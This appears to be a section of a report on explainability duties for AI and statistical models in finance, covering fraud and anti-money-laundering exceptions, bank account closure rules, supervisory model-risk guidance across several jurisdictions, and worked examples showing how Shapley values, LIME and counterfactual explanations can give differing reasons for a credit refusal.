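A lender benefits if an applicant who is told that her debts are too high pays them down, but an insurer that explains why it flagged a claim can help fraudsters avoid detection. For example, if it tells a claimant that it flagged him for claiming within ten days of buying the policy, fraudsters can learn to wait longer. The IAIS recognises this and accepts that insurers may be unable to give consumers details of how they detect fraud.

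The AI Act's credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The Act's preamble says that systems provided for in EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk, but gives no detailed reason. The likely reasons are the public interest in catching fraud and the risk of teaching people to evade detection. The exclusion matters most when a lender runs a fraud check on a loan application alongside its credit model. Software that looks for money laundering wouldn't need the exclusion, because it doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness.

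This harms honest customers, since a fraud model can block a legitimate payment or delay a genuine claim, and the person affected learns less than a refused borrower would. The GDPR still applies, although EU and national law can restrict its rights in order to prevent crime.

### The offence of tipping off

Anti-money-laundering laws can make an explanation illegal. Banks must report suspicious activity to the authorities, and a suspect who learns of a report may move the money or destroy evidence. Under section 333A of the UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, someone in a regulated business commits an offence by disclosing that someone has made such a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. The maximum penalty is two years in prison and a fine. The offence also covers disclosing internal reports to the bank's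 nominated officer, the employee who receives staff members' suspicions.

The Court of Appeal first considered the part of the tipping-off offence that covers investigations in *R v Osmond* (2026). A solicitor had told a client that the Serious Fraud Office was asking about a London property purchase, and had later discussed with him how to answer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Court of Appeal clarifies scope of POCA "tipping off" offence*, the court held that prosecutors need only prove that the disclosure was likely to prejudice the investigation when the solicitor made it, not that it did any harm. The firm adds that the offence requires no intent. But section 333D of the Proceeds of Crime Act protects a person who neither knew nor suspected that the disclosure was likely to cause prejudice.

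Banks tend to stay silent about more than the offence covers. It applies to reports and investigations, and a bank may still be able to discuss the underlying facts. In a New Zealand case, Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank under no obligation to give reason for closing account* (2026), the bank told a customer that it had decided to close his accounts after an anti-money-laundering review, though its terms didn't oblige it to give a reason. But a British employee who could go to prison for saying too much has little incentive to find out how much she can safely say.

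US law makes a similar distinction. A bank may not tell a customer that it has reported a transaction, but the ban doesn't generally cover the facts behind the report. A lender that refuses an application because it couldn't verify the applicant's income can give that reason under Regulation B without mentioning any report.

From July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will let firms use AI in customer checks if a human has a meaningful part in decisions such as refusing or ending a customer relationship. Customers will be able to obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a report of suspicion.

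### A closed account in the United Kingdom

Until 2026, British payment rules let a bank close most accounts with two months' notice and no explanation. The practice became a political issue in 2023, when the politician Nigel Farage threatened to sue after the private bank Coutts closed his account. The Financial Ombudsman Service later received around 4,000 complaints in one year about banks closing or refusing to open accounts, according to Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*.

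*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* require a bank to give a customer at least 90 days' notice before closing an account and to explain how to complain. The bank's reasons must be "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the closure. These rules cover contracts entered into on or after 28 April 2026 and apply whether or not the bank used software.

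A hypothetical customer, Priya, opens a bank account in June 2026 to sell second-hand cameras online. In October the bank's monitoring software flags 20 payments from strangers, each of which she forwarded to an overseas account within an hour. An employee reviews the alert, and the bank decides to close the account. What Priya learns depends on what the bank has concluded.

| The bank's conclusion | Notice | Reasons |
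| --- | --- | --- |
| Her trade is lawful, but the bank doesn't want accounts that send money abroad in this way | At least 90 days | Detailed and specific |
| She misdescribed her business when she applied, and the bank would otherwise have rejected her | Without delay, with no minimum period | Detailed and specific |
| The bank can't complete the identity and background checks that money-laundering law requires | None required | None required |
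| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used the account for serious crime | None required | None required, and revealing a report could be an offence |

In the first case, the bank could probably comply by telling Priya that it was closing the account because of the rapid transfers abroad. It wouldn't have to explain how the software weighed them. The bank would be unwise to write only that she no longer fits its "risk appetite", which was the only reason HSBC gave a business customer in a Financial Ombudsman Service case under the older rules. A customer learns about as much from that phrase as from being told that she failed the lender's internal standards, an explanation that Regulation B forbids in the United States.

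The fourth case resolves most of the conflict with the tipping-off offence, because a bank that has reported a customer will usually have reasonable grounds for its suspicion. The government made this exception easier to use after banks objected to the draft. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) records that the Treasury lowered the test from a reasonable *belief* that a serious crime was involved to reasonable grounds to suspect one. If the bank must send Priya a notice but part of the explanation would break another law, the other law prevails "to the extent of the conflict", so the bank would leave out that part and still have to give her the rest.

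Under the new duty, banks must explain ordinary account closures, so Priya may guess from an abrupt, unexplained one that the bank suspects her. Customers could infer little from silence when banks explained almost nothing. The exceptions partly hide the bank's suspicion, since it can also omit the notice for reasons such as immigration law or an order from the FCA. But a customer who has no immigration problem and has not been asked for documents could rule out several of these.

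If Priya had opened her account in 2025, the bank would owe her two months' notice but no reasons, even if it didn't suspect her of anything. The same is true of most existing accounts. The Financial Ombudsman Service's advice only partly reflects the change. Its page for customers, *Bank accounts*, says that banks should give reasons for closing the newer accounts if they can. Its page for firms, *Bank account closures*, still says that they don't have to explain, which is now true only of older accounts and the exceptions.

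Priya can complain to the ombudsman whether or not she gets reasons, and the ombudsman expects the bank to provide a clear explanation and supporting evidence. In one case under the older rules, the Bank of Scotland gave the Financial Ombudsman Service its reasons in confidence and didn't have to tell the customer. This resembles the CJEU's solution for trade secrets, where an authority or court sees the disputed information first. Such a review protects Priya if the bank closed her account out of prejudice. It is less useful if the bank made a factual mistake, because she may be the only person who knows that the 20 strangers were buying cameras, and nobody has told her that the payments are the issue. An HSBC customer made a related complaint to the ombudsman, saying that without the reason for the closure he couldn't prevent another one.

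## What must a bank be able to explain to its supervisor?

A bank has to account for its models to its supervisor even when it may lawfully keep the reasons for a decision from a customer. A model that underestimates risk across a loan book can do far more damage than one bad loan. Supervisors set out most of their expectations in guidance on model risk management, which usually implies a need for explainability without naming it.

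### Explainability by another name

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared six guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors. All six cover governance, documentation, validation, monitoring and bought-in models. Authorities have since replaced or withdrawn three of them, including both American ones, but the common approach remains.

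Suppose a bank builds a neural network to decide credit card applications. Its developers have to document the model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. If the model were a scorecard, they could explain why a missed payment lowers the score by 50 points. But even complete technical documentation of the network would not show why a missed payment affects its output as it does, so the documentation may fall short of what some supervisors expect. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, wants the methodology to be clear to everyone with a stake in the model.

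The bank's validators then assess the network's "conceptual soundness": roughly, whether its design suits its purpose. Suppose they notice that the network gives higher scores to applicants who once took a payment holiday on another loan. Tests on past applicants can show that this improved the predictions. To judge whether it will continue to, they need some idea of why it worked.

Banks also need what American supervisors call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. This is difficult unless someone can state the model's assumptions.

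Staff face the same difficulty after launch, when they monitor the network's results. If defaults rise and the bank knows that the network relies heavily on stated income, it can check whether applicants have begun to exaggerate their incomes. Without that knowledge, it can see that the predictions have worsened but has little idea where to look. Some models also update themselves as new data arrive, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing rules do not make clear which updates count as a change to the model.

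Supervisors differ most over models that banks buy. The American guidance of 2011 let banks that couldn't see inside a vendor's model rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparisons with other models. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts validation based on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank must treat any third-party model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, that requirement would rule out almost every commercial language model, because banks that license these models don't know how the developers trained them.

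All these supervisors expect more work on riskier models, and they usually count a model's opacity towards its risk. The neural network and the scorecard would decide the same applications, so they matter equally to the bank. But the network would probably get a higher risk rating and so face more frequent and thorough validation, which it is less able to pass. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

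The result is still reasonable, since an engineer would also inspect a bridge more closely if its drawings were missing. A more practical problem is that the bank assigns the rating itself, and can save its staff much work by rating an opaque model low-risk.

### The American guidance of April 2026

For 15 years, the main American text was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It set an explainability standard in effect, though not by name, by requiring banks to document their models in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operated, its limitations and its key assumptions.

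On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the new definition of a model is narrower, covering only "complex" quantitative methods and leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A bank's policy of refusing everyone with a recent bankruptcy would therefore not count as a model.

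The agencies mention interpretability once, saying that validators may find it important to evaluate the theory behind some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Because these two methods are alternatives, a bank could validate its neural network by checking that its predictions match those of another model, without finding out why either model makes them. If both models learned from the same flawed records, their predictions would match but be wrong.

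The section on documentation is now two sentences long. It describes documentation as helping with continuity and with tracking recommendations, and no longer includes the test of whether an unfamiliar reader could understand the model. A bank with an urgent business need can start using a model before validating it, if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers suitable controls. Effective challenge remains, as does the expectation that a bank will develop an understanding of any model it buys, including the model's design and the data behind it.

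*Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the agencies' removal of SR 11-7, also rescinded the OCC's examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The handbook was probably the greater loss for explainability. In the 2021 edition, the OCC had told examiners to check whether banks considered explainability when rating their models. If a model's soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. SR 26-2 contains nothing this specific about explainability.

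Banks also face less risk if they ignore the guidance. The Federal Reserve and its partners state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", though they may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor control of models. The OCC (2026) described the revision as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners criticised banks for falling short of it. If an examiner now finds that nobody at a bank can explain its credit model, the examiner must connect that failure to a violation of law or an unsafe practice to criticise the bank.

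The change may be smaller in day-to-day supervision than on paper. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, expects the guidance to shape what examiners look for even though it is not binding, and advises banks to review their practices against it.

The agencies excluded from SR 26-2 both generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving", left banks to work out suitable controls, and planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI by themselves. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee in August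 that the agencies should reverse the exclusion because it leaves the riskiest and least understood systems without rules.

The guidance leaves out generative models, and the agencies wrote no other tests for them in April. There was a technical reason to exclude them. The guidance relies heavily on comparing a model's numerical estimates with what later happened, and a chatbot's answer to a customer often has no later outcome to check it against. But that is a reason to write different tests for generative models.

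### A guide for examiners of "super intelligence"

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for its examiners, on 4 November 2026. It refers to AI as "super intelligence" (SI), the name that federal agencies adopted after an executive order that autumn. The OCC (2026) intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems, since SR 26-2 covers the rest. Its sixteen components range from data governance and testing to what a bank should do when a system fails.

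According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explainability is only one of several factors a bank may weigh when classifying a system's risk under the OCC's framework. Others include whether anyone can reverse the decision and how independently the system acts. The OCC says that using AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations, but acknowledges that a system's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

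The OCC also suggests that banks classify systems by their potential consequences, the power banks give them and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This softens the paradox of the older guidelines, because an unexplainable model no longer gets a high risk rating just for being complex.

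The framework creates no duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks still have reason to read it, because it lists what an examiner might ask about.

On 23 November, Better Markets objected that the OCC had not addressed the risk that AI will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and had left banks to decide how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision that involves AI, and independent audits of lending models.

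The OCC could fairly answer that existing law already requires reasons for refusing credit, and that a guide for examiners can't weaken that law. Most credit-scoring models are also neither generative nor agentic, so they come under SR 26-2. The objection is stronger for newer uses, such as a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements and recommends a decision. If the bank refuses the applicant, it must still give her the principal reasons, but neither SR 26-2 nor the framework sets a standard for checking that those reasons are the ones that led to the model's recommendation.

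Phillip Basil, another director at Better Markets, added that the OCC had omitted the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and was inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. Morrison Foerster reports that the framework does mention boards and senior managers, but says only that they "may" name accountable executives and set an appetite for SI risk. The OCC also tells examiners that banks do not need a separate appetite for SI risk. These positions are compatible, but a board cannot tell from them whether the OCC would prefer it to set one.

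Some doubt that banks need new rules. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, September 2026) argues that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. Harker is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

### Britain, Canada, Switzerland and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They apply to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and they cover all of those banks' models. The British definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so a language model can fall within it, whereas the American definition covers only methods that produce "quantitative estimates".

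The British principles are also more explicit about explanation. The Authority lists poor explainability among the factors that make a model complex, and more complex models get a higher rating. Model users must understand the model's merits and limitations. A bank must also make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework. Because that manager answers to the Authority, they have a personal reason to ask the developers for an explanation that makes sense.

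Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. OSFI was unusually direct about explanation in its November 2023 draft. Validators were to make sure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model, and the bank had to be able to explain how the model reached an outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that a deep neural network might not meet such a requirement if supervisors applied it strictly.

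OSFI had already indicated, in its 2023 report with the Global Risk Institute, that the appropriate level of explanation would depend on what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much the use matters, and how complex the model is. Under that approach, a bank might have to explain its mortgage model fully but say very little about a tool that sorts incoming email.

In guidance 08/2024, issued in December 2024, the Swiss supervisor FINMA raises the concern that people can't critically assess a result they can't understand, explain or reproduce. When FINMA reviews an application in depth, it tries to understand what drives the results or how the application behaves under different conditions, so that it can judge whether the results are plausible and robust. A bank can show how an application behaves without anyone following the model's arithmetic. For example, it could raise the income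 of a thousand test applicants, change nothing else, and show that none of their scores fell. FINMA would learn something useful about a neural network from this test, but only about the inputs the bank thought to vary.

FINMA's guidance points out risks and describes what FINMA has seen at the firms it supervises, but it doesn't create binding rules. Singapore has taken a similar approach so far. In a 2024 review of banks, the Monetary Authority of Singapore found no established methods for explaining what generative AI produces. For some newer uses, correct answers to test the output against were also hard to find.

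In November 2025 the Authority consulted on proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. A firm would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and set its controls accordingly, including those on explainability. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and AI agents, which the American agencies excluded on the grounds that they are novel.

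Regulators could also change what counts as an explanation for language models. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as acting comptroller until 2025, has called for a more decision-focused approach that takes advantage of how these models differ from others.

### European capital models and the AI Act

Banks must hold capital, mostly their shareholders' money, to absorb losses. A supervisor can allow a bank to calculate part of the requirement with its own model of how likely borrowers are to default. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first proposed this for credit risk in 2001. It warned that a "black box" that the bank's own staff didn't understand well would give no confidence in the results.

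The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation turned that concern into binding rules. A bank must document the theory and assumptions behind its model, add human judgement to the model's results, and base its estimates on the main drivers of risk. Those estimates must be "plausible and intuitive", and senior managers must have a good understanding of how the rating system works.

That last test is a problem for machine learning because, as the Dutch central bank and markets authority have pointed out, AI sometimes produces results that look wrong to an expert but are better estimates than those of a traditional model. A supervisor who insists on intuitive results may therefore reject a real improvement, but dropping the test would remove a simple way of catching errors, since many counterintuitive results are just mistakes in the data. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro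 area's largest banks, took a middle course in its revised guide of July 2025 by allowing banks to use machine learning in capital models if they can explain the models adequately and if better performance justifies the added complexity. At least one bank, Intesa Sanpaolo in Italy, has used machine learning to calculate its capital for credit risk.

From December 2027, the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess consumers' creditworthiness. The provider must prepare technical documentation and design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions for use must include, where applicable, information that helps deployers explain the output. A bank that deploys the system must assign people to oversee it who understand its limits, know that people tend to trust software too much, and have the authority to override it.

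These rules should help banks that buy models from vendors. An American bank has to negotiate with a vendor for enough information to validate a model, while EU law will require the vendor to supply some of it. Banks can meet several of the Act's duties, including those on documentation and monitoring, largely through the governance that banking law already requires. Their financial supervisors will normally enforce these duties.

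According to the Act's preamble, systems that calculate capital requirements under EU law should not count as high-risk. This exclusion is hard to apply in practice because capital rules also require a bank to use its internal ratings in real credit decisions, so that it can't show the supervisor a flattering model and use another for lending. The same consumer credit model can therefore count as high-risk when it assesses an applicant but not when it calculates capital.

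The table compares what each authority expects.

| Guidance or law | Legal force | Generative AI | What the bank has to explain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US, SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | Excluded | Why the design is sound, or how the model compares with others |
| US, OCC framework | No expectations for banks | Main subject | Nothing specific; explainability may affect the risk rating |
| UK, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Can fall within the definition | The model's merits and limitations |
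| Canada, E-23 | Supervisory guideline from May 2027 | Included with other AI | In the 2023 draft, how the model arrived at an outcome |
| Switzerland, FINMA 08/2024 | Non-binding guidance | Included with other AI | What drives the results, or how the application behaves |
| Singapore, 2025 proposal | Non-binding guidelines | Expressly included | Depends on the impact, complexity and reliance |
| EU, capital rules | Binding | No separate rule | Why the estimates are plausible and intuitive |
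| EU, AI Act | Binding from December 2027 | Included if the use is high-risk | How to interpret the output and oversee the system |

### Should a better model need less explanation?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that strict explainability rules would keep banks from using some of their best models. They want authorities to issue guidance for all important uses of models, since much of the existing guidance focuses on capital. They also want authorities to demand more explanation where more is at stake. A bank with a black-box model might have to use several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough.

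They also propose waivers that would let a supervisor allow a model that misses the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the outputs are stable, closer monitoring, and stronger human oversight. It might also install circuit breakers, which halt the model automatically in extreme conditions. Where a failure could seriously harm the bank or its customers, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

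The case for waivers is that a bank also does harm by using a less accurate model. The American research organisation FinRegLab (2026) lists two kinds of error that machine learning can reduce: refusing people who would have repaid, and lending to people who can't repay. Neither group gains much from a model that makes more mistakes, even if those mistakes can be explained well.

The proposal's weakness is that most of its safeguards show whether a model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose that borrowers who took a payment holiday during a pandemic rarely defaulted, because government support kept them solvent. The support has ended, but the neural network still gives higher scores to applicants who once took a payment holiday. It would pass every stability test, because it makes the same mistake each time. A circuit breaker would not trip, because nothing would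 look extreme. Monitoring would reveal the problem only once enough of the new borrowers had defaulted, which could take years. An employee overseeing the network would see a high score and no reason to doubt it. A rough account of what drove the scores could have exposed the mistake before the bank lent anything.

Waivers therefore look safer where a bank learns quickly whether the model was right. A bank usually finds out within weeks whether a card payment was fraudulent, but may not know for a decade whether a mortgage was a good risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would tie waivers to how risky the use is, but they don't discuss how long mistakes take to show. A waiver would apply only to the supervisor's own standards, so the bank would still have its duties to explain decisions to customers.

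### Do complex models predict better?

The argument for waivers depends on complex models bringing benefits that outweigh their drawbacks, and OSFI and the Global Risk Institute doubt that they always do so. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued since 2019 that for important decisions based on well-organised data, such as the income and debt figures on a loan application, an interpretable model can usually perform as well as a complex one. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team at Duke University built an interpretable model for home-equity loans that was about as accurate as the best black boxes. That result comes from one dataset with a few dozen variables, so it is weak evidence about models that process text or years of individual transactions, where complex methods have a clearer advantage.

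This evidence weakens the general case for waivers more than the case for any particular waiver, because a bank would have to prove each time that the complex model performs better. Before discussing waivers, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers justify a complex model by measuring its improvement over simpler ones in scenarios with substantially different inputs. If OSFI is right about a particular loan book, the complex model will fail that comparison and the bank will not need a waiver.

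The comparison is informative only if the simple model is well built. A team that has spent a year on a neural network has little reason to spend another month improving the scorecard it hopes to beat. To address this, supervisors could have the bank's validators or an outside firm build the simple model.

They would also have to decide what "significantly" means. For example, a scorecard and a neural network might each approve 100,000 borrowers, of whom 3% default under the scorecard and 2.8% under the network. The difference of 200 defaults would be statistically significant. If each default costs €5,000, the network would save €1 million. That may be a lot for the bank, but a supervisor could reasonably find it too little to justify a model that nobody can properly explain, particularly if the advantage comes from good years and might disappear in a recession.

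### Tighter limits for capital models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate capital. A bank generally prefers to hold less capital, so it has an incentive to estimate its risk as low, and depositors or taxpayers may bear some of the loss if the estimate is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues fear that a ban, though simple, would discourage banks from developing good AI models for managing risk.

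As a compromise, they suggest that a supervisor could either allow complex AI models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or impose a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Under the current Basel standard, once fully phased in, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula gives.

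A stricter floor for AI models could defeat its purpose. A bank might have risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard formula, €75 billion under its traditional internal model and €65 billion under a new AI model. The existing 72.5% floor would raise the AI model's figure to €72.5 billion, so the bank would still gain by switching. An 80% floor for AI models would raise it to €80 billion, and the bank would need less capital if it kept the old model, even if the new one were more accurate.

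Restricting the models to certain exposures avoids this problem. A supervisor might allow them for credit cards, where a bank sees thousands of defaults a year and can check the models' estimates against them, but not for loans to large companies, which default so rarely that a wrong model could go unnoticed for a long time.

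## Do explanation methods give accurate and useful reasons?

Post hoc methods can accurately answer a narrow question about a model, but different methods answer different questions, and explanation duties rarely specify which question a firm must answer. A lender can therefore give a refused applicant a true reason that doesn't help her. Experiments also suggest that people who learn more about how an algorithm works can become worse at noticing its mistakes.

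### Shapley values

The best-known feature-attribution method comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who achieve more in some combinations than in others. In credit scoring, the players are the features (inputs such as income), and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score. SHAP, the common software version, dates from 2017.

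A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the gap over all orders in which the features could be added. For feature i out of n features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

S is any set of features that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of features in it, and Σ adds up the results for every such set. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller positive whole number, and 0! counts as 1. v(S) is the change in the score when the features in S take the real applicant's values and the others keep the reference applicant's. The last bracket is therefore the further change when feature i also takes the real applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

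*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a paper on credit risk models, notes that only the Shapley value has all three of these properties: the features' values add up to the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline, a feature's value doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, and a missing feature gets zero. These properties make the division orderly, but it may still not tell an applicant what they want to know.

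### One refusal, three rankings

Suppose a lender's pass mark is 640. A reference applicant scores 700 and the real applicant scores 580. They differ in income, card use (the share of their card limit they have borrowed) and length of credit history. The table shows the score when only some features take the real applicant's values.

| Features with the real applicant's values | Points lost | Score |
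| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 700 |
| Income | 40 | 660 |
| Card use | 30 | 670 |
| Short history | 10 | 690 |
| Income and card use | 70 | 630 |
| Income and short history | 50 | 650 |
| Card use and short history | 80 | 620 |
| All three | 120 | 580 |

Income lowers the score by 40 points whatever the other two features are. Card use alone lowers it by 30 points and short history alone by 10, but together they lower it by 80, because this model deducts more for heavy card use when someone has a short history.

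A lender that starts from the reference applicant and changes one feature at a time will put income first. Shapley values instead average each feature's effect over the six possible orders of changing the three features. Card use lowers the score by 30 points in the three orders where it changes before history and by 70 in the three where it changes after, so its average is 50. The same calculation gives 40 for income and 30 for history. The method splits the 40 extra points equally between card use and history.

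The lender could also start from the real applicant and change one feature at a time to its reference level. Changing her income gives her a score of 620, a longer history gives her 630, and lower card use gives her 650.

| Question | Income | Card use | Short history |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much would this feature alone cost the reference applicant? | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| What is the feature's average contribution (its Shapley value)? | 40 | 50 | 30 |
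| How much would the real applicant gain by repairing it alone? | 40 | 70 | 50 |

All three rankings are correct. But if an applicant reads that income was the main reason and raises hers to the reference level, she will still be 20 points short. Only better card use would get her the loan, and it is second in the first ranking.

Regulation B doesn't settle which ranking a US lender should use. Its commentary allows two comparison groups, but it is written for models that score each factor separately, and here the effect of card use on the score depends on history. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU came closer to choosing the third question when it suggested telling CK how different data would have changed the result.

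The explanation also depends on the choice of reference applicant. If the reference applicant has an equally short history and would score 690, card use accounts for 70 points of the 110-point difference, income for 40 and history for none. An applicant who sees only the final percentages can't tell which comparison the lender made.

Real models often have too many features for the values to be calculated exactly. Three features make eight combinations, but 20 make more than a million, so software estimates the values from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

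### LIME and counterfactual explanations

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates how a model treats one applicant and others like them. It generates many similar applicants, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula gives each feature a fixed weight, and those weights are the explanation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) measures the formula's faithfulness to the model by the average squared difference between their outputs across similar applicants.

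The width of the neighbourhood is a choice. Suppose a simplified version of LIME invents neighbours of the refused applicant by keeping each of her real values nine times out of ten and otherwise substituting the reference value. With enough neighbours, the formula attributes 66 lost points to card use, 46 to short history and 40 to income. If the software keeps each of her real values only half the time, the figures become 50, 30 and 40, so income overtakes short history even though the model and the applicant are the same.

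The software also picks the neighbours at random, so the weights can differ between runs. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* cites research that found this instability. A bank could reduce the instability by generating more neighbours or fixing the random draw, though fixing the draw only makes the answer repeatable.

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change that would have reversed a refusal, so someone has to define "smallest" first. Earning £5,000 more and cutting card use from 90% to 60% of the limit are changes in different units, and the software needs a rule for comparing them. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that most programs then use rules of thumb to search, so they find a close alternative but not necessarily the closest.

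There can be several such alternatives. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) used the German Credit dataset, a standard benchmark of 1,000 loan applicants, and took one applicant whose creditworthiness the models scored at only 0.144. Three search methods each found changes that raised the score to at least 0.8, and a lender could truthfully have given the applicant any of these answers.

A counterfactual explanation can be true without giving the applicant anything to act on. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old who learns that the lender would have approved someone of 50 or younger. He can't change his age, though he might use the explanation as evidence of age discrimination. If cancelling some credit cards would also have reversed the decision, he could do that. Researchers call advice that people can act on "actionable recourse", and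 a program can provide it only if someone has specified which features people can change.

### How much the methods disagree on credit data

On the German Credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) compared three attribution methods with rule-based explanations, which state conditions under which the model gives a certain result. The three attribution methods agreed on numerical features, but the rules pointed in the opposite direction. The attribution methods treated an overdrawn current account as a sign of bad credit, while the rules did not link it strongly to either outcome. A bank that checked one attribution method against another would have learned little from their agreement, since similar methods can miss the same things.

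Other comparisons show more agreement. In *Aumann-SHAP*, two ways of dividing an improvement among the features agreed on the features' priority in 87.7% of cases on the same data. But disagreement in about one case in eight is a lot for a lender that sends thousands of notices a month. The two methods, one of which splits joint effects equally as in the worked example, diverged where the features interacted strongly, and complex models are attractive partly because they capture such interactions.

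The order of the reasons can also depend on which model the lender trained. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest predictors kept stable ranks, while those in the middle often changed rank substantially. The paper warns that a high-ranking feature may be unsuitable as a stated reason if its rank is unstable. An American notice usually lists up to four reasons. On this evidence, the first is probably stable, but the third and fourth may well come from the unstable middle. The study covers only one dataset, so the point at which ranks become unreliable could differ for another lender.

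There are several ways to calculate Shapley values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) tested several of them in a working fraud-detection environment and found that they differed systematically in sparsity (how few features an explanation relies on) and in faithfulness to the model. If a regulator only told firms to use Shapley values, much of the result would depend on the software's settings.

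More computing power would remove sampling errors, but an exact explanation can still mislead. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has a recorded default or a low income. Half of all applicants have a default and half, independently, have a low income, so the lender refuses 75% of them. One applicant has a default and a high income. SHAP explains the difference between her 100% chance of refusal and the 75% average by attributing +37.5 percentage points to the default and −12.5 to her income. The negative figure could suggest to a reader that her income counted in her favour, but the lender would have refused her at any income.

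This error would do little harm in a refusal notice, which would still name the default. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects further cases in which exact SHAP scores mislead about which features matter, including some with continuous inputs and outputs. These cases were constructed to make a theoretical point, so they show that correctly calculated scores can mislead, but not how often they do in real lending.

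One reason for the confusion is that researchers often propose explanation methods without defining their goals. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Without such a definition, nobody can say which of two conflicting explanations is wrong.

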